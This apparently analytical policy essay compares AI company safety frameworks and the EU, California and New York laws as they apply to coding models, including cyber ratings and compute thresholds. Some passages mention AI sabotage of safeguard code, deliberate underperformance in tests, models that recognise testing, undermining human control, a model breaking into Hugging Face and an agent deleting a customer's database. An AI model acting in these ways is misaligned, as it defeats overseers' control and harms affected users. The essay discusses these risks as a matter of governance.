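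The cyber ratings of OpenAI's models then rose two levels in about nine months. In December 2025, GPT-5.2-Codex was below "High", though OpenAI expected models to get there soon. GPT-5.6 Sol later reached "High". In August 2026, after tests showed large advances in coding and hacking, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, was "Critical". It confirmed that rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra*.

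A model is "Critical" in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and write working exploits for them without human help. It is also "Critical" if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal.

At the "Critical" level, safeguards must be in place during development, whether or not OpenAI plans a release. Version 2 of the framework also requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet the "Critical" standard. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI put its largest training run on hold and, from 7 August, monitored all use of Astra with tools. On 17 November it released GPT-6.2 Astra, which is also rated "Critical". The rating therefore requires stronger safeguards but does not ban a model, and the framework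 leaves the final decision to OpenAI's chief executive or a deputy.

Automated AI research is the other threshold that a coding company should expect to reach early. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that Astra has reached "High" for AI self-improvement, while its sister model GPT-6.2 Sol has not.

The companies measure this danger so differently that the same model could be above one company's threshold and well below another's. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before. If AI caused that speedup, it might well count as a substantial acceleration under Google DeepMind's definition. OpenAI's "Critical" level requires either a superhuman AI researcher or progress five times as fast as in 2024, sustained for several months. If OpenAI relied on the second condition alone, it would learn that it had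 crossed the threshold only after months of very fast progress.

Anthropic had moved from version 2.2 of its policy to version 3.1 by June 2026, according to METR's *Published company policies*. In February it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, a decision critics cited in a public statement against the company in November. OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting its framework because the framework no longer fitted the systems the company was building.

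Sabotage, which matters a lot for coding agents, has the weakest thresholds. Version 2 of OpenAI's framework lists "undermining safeguards" as a research area, along with autonomous replication and deliberate underperformance in tests. One of its examples of undermining safeguards is a model that plants vulnerabilities in safeguard code. None of the three areas has a threshold at which OpenAI must take a specific action. Google DeepMind has draft levels for a model that understands its situation and is stealthy enough to undermine human control, but it calls them illustrative.

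Rules for internal use are also uneven. OpenAI's framework covers important agents that only its own staff use, if they are substantially more capable than earlier systems, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on internal deployment. Google DeepMind's research threshold applies to further development as well as release, but its regular risk assessments start only with a model's first external release.

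### Three laws and one coding model

Company policies are promises that the company can rewrite. Laws are harder to change, but the main AI laws cover only models that meet certain definitions.

A company could train a large model on programs, their comments and their manuals, and sell it only as part of a programming tool. Whether the law covers this model depends on how general it is, how much computing power the company used to train it and, in the United States, how much money the company makes.

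| Law | Generality | Training computation | Company revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The model "displays significant generality" | Over 10²³ operations as a guide; over 10²⁵ for presumed systemic risk | No minimum |
| California's SB 53 | The model is "designed for generality of output" | Over 10²⁶ | Over $500 million a year for the fullest duties |
| New York's RAISE Act | No such test in the bill of June 2025; later amendments brought the Act closer to California's | Over 10²⁶ | Over $500 million a year |

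**Computing power** is the clearest test because a developer can calculate it. A common estimate multiplies a model's parameters by the number of tokens (word fragments) it trains on and by 6. With 200 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens, the coding model would need about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the European threshold for systemic risk but only about a quarter of the American threshold. California also counts reinforcement learning, which coding companies use heavily, so a model that took 6 × 10²⁵ operations to pretrain and 5 × 10²⁵ in reinforcement learning would exceed its threshold.

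The calculation is less clear for a company that starts with someone else's open model. Under the European Commission's guidelines, such a company generally becomes responsible for the modified model if it uses more than a third as much computation to modify the model as was used to train the original. In California, lawyers could disagree about whether the original developer's computation counts towards the company's total.

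The EU AI Act covers models capable of "competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks", "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market". Selling a broad model only to programmers therefore doesn't exempt it. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, for example, would clearly be covered.

It is harder to tell whether the code-only model counts as general-purpose. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a model is general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ operations to train and "can generate language". Our model seems to qualify because it writes comments and answers requests in English. But the guidelines exclude models that can do only a narrow set of tasks, such as a model for transcribing speech, even if it took 10²⁴ operations to train.

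The company's lawyers would argue that programming is one trade, like transcription. A regulator could answer that designing a database, translating old banking software, finding a security hole and explaining a program to a beginner are distinct tasks. The regulator's argument seems stronger, because few activities are as varied as programming. The company would have a better case if the model could produce only code.

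If the model counts as general-purpose and its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that it poses systemic risk. The company can contest this, but the model's hacking ability would make that difficult. The EU's code of practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply, lists four risks to assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber-attack; and harmful manipulation. Even a company that sells only a coding tool would have to consider manipulation.

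**Generality in the United States.** California law counts a model as a frontier model only if it is "trained on a broad data set", "designed for generality of output" and "adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks". The company could dispute all three, but its best chance is with "designed for", which refers to the developer's intent rather than to what the model turns out to do, as the European word "displays" does. A developer could sincerely design a programming tool and still end up with a model that can take over a corporate network.

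The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 avoided this problem. It defined a frontier model mainly by computation and cost, so a large enough code-only model would have qualified whether or not it was general. The Act was later amended to follow California's law more closely, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. To the extent that it now uses California's definition of a general model, it is also unclear whether it covers coding models.

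**Revenue.** The American revenue test can exempt a dangerous model because its developer earns too little. A startup with no product could train a code-only model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and use it privately to automate AI research. In California, the startup would at most be a "frontier developer", which has lighter duties than a "large frontier developer" and does not have to publish a safety framework. The test also uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a fast-growing coding company might be earning at a rate of $1 billion a year by December and still fall below the $500 million threshold for that year.

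**Internal use.** California is more explicit than most companies about models that never go on sale. A large developer must review its risk assessments before using a frontier model extensively inside the company. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months. The EU's AI Act mainly covers models that a company places on the market. Its recitals exclude some purely internal uses, but they also say that models with systemic risk should always carry their obligations, so lawyers could disagree about whether the Act applies to a coding model that only builds other models.

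Even where SB 53 applies, its definition of catastrophe fits some coding risks better than others. A single incident must cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A cyber-attack counts if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". An agent that robbed an exchange by itself could meet this condition. If thieves used the same agent to write their exploits but directed the robbery themselves, as people presumably did in the Binance theft, the clause might not apply. Faster AI research counts only if it leads to one of the listed harms.

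### Should rules follow what a model can do, or what it is for?

One view is that the rules should depend on a model's measured capability rather than its intended purpose. A thief could use a stolen coding model for something other than coding, just as a customer can use Claude Code to file a tax return. The history of OpenAI's coding models also supports this view, since a rule based on their purpose would have missed their biology capabilities.

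But a company can apply such a rule only if it measures capability correctly. OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because, as its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki told reporters, it had underestimated what the model could do. Measurement will get harder as more models recognise when they are being tested. Capability rules also miss accidents that require very little ability, such as a careless agent deleting a customer's database with a password it already has.

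Supporters of regulating AI by intended use can reply that much of the actual harm depends on a system's access and purpose. An agent poses far more risk with access to a hospital's patient records than in a student's sandbox. Nvidia's policy partly reflects this by basing its risk categories on a model's intended use and autonomy as well as its capabilities. A use-based rule could also spare a small company the cost of studying whether a tool that only edits programs can manipulate people.

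Regulating a coding agent by its use is difficult because its use is nearly always "writing software". The AI Act has strict rules for AI that serves as a safety component in, for example, a water supply. If a coding agent writes an ordinary program that controls the pumps, those rules may not apply, because the program may not be AI and the agent isn't part of the water system. The agent's mistake could still contaminate the water. Use-based rules also barely cover a model that nobody outside the company uses, even if it is helping to train the next one.

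On balance, a model's capability is a better basis than its intended use for deciding whether it needs dangerous-capability tests and strong security, because describing a model differently doesn't change what it can do. Intended use is better for deciding what access a particular agent should have. A company could reasonably use a model's narrow purpose to decide which tests to run first, but it should have evidence about the model itself before it skips any. For a code-only model, a cheap initial test of biological knowledge would provide some of that evidence, and the company could save the expensive trials for a model that scored well on it.
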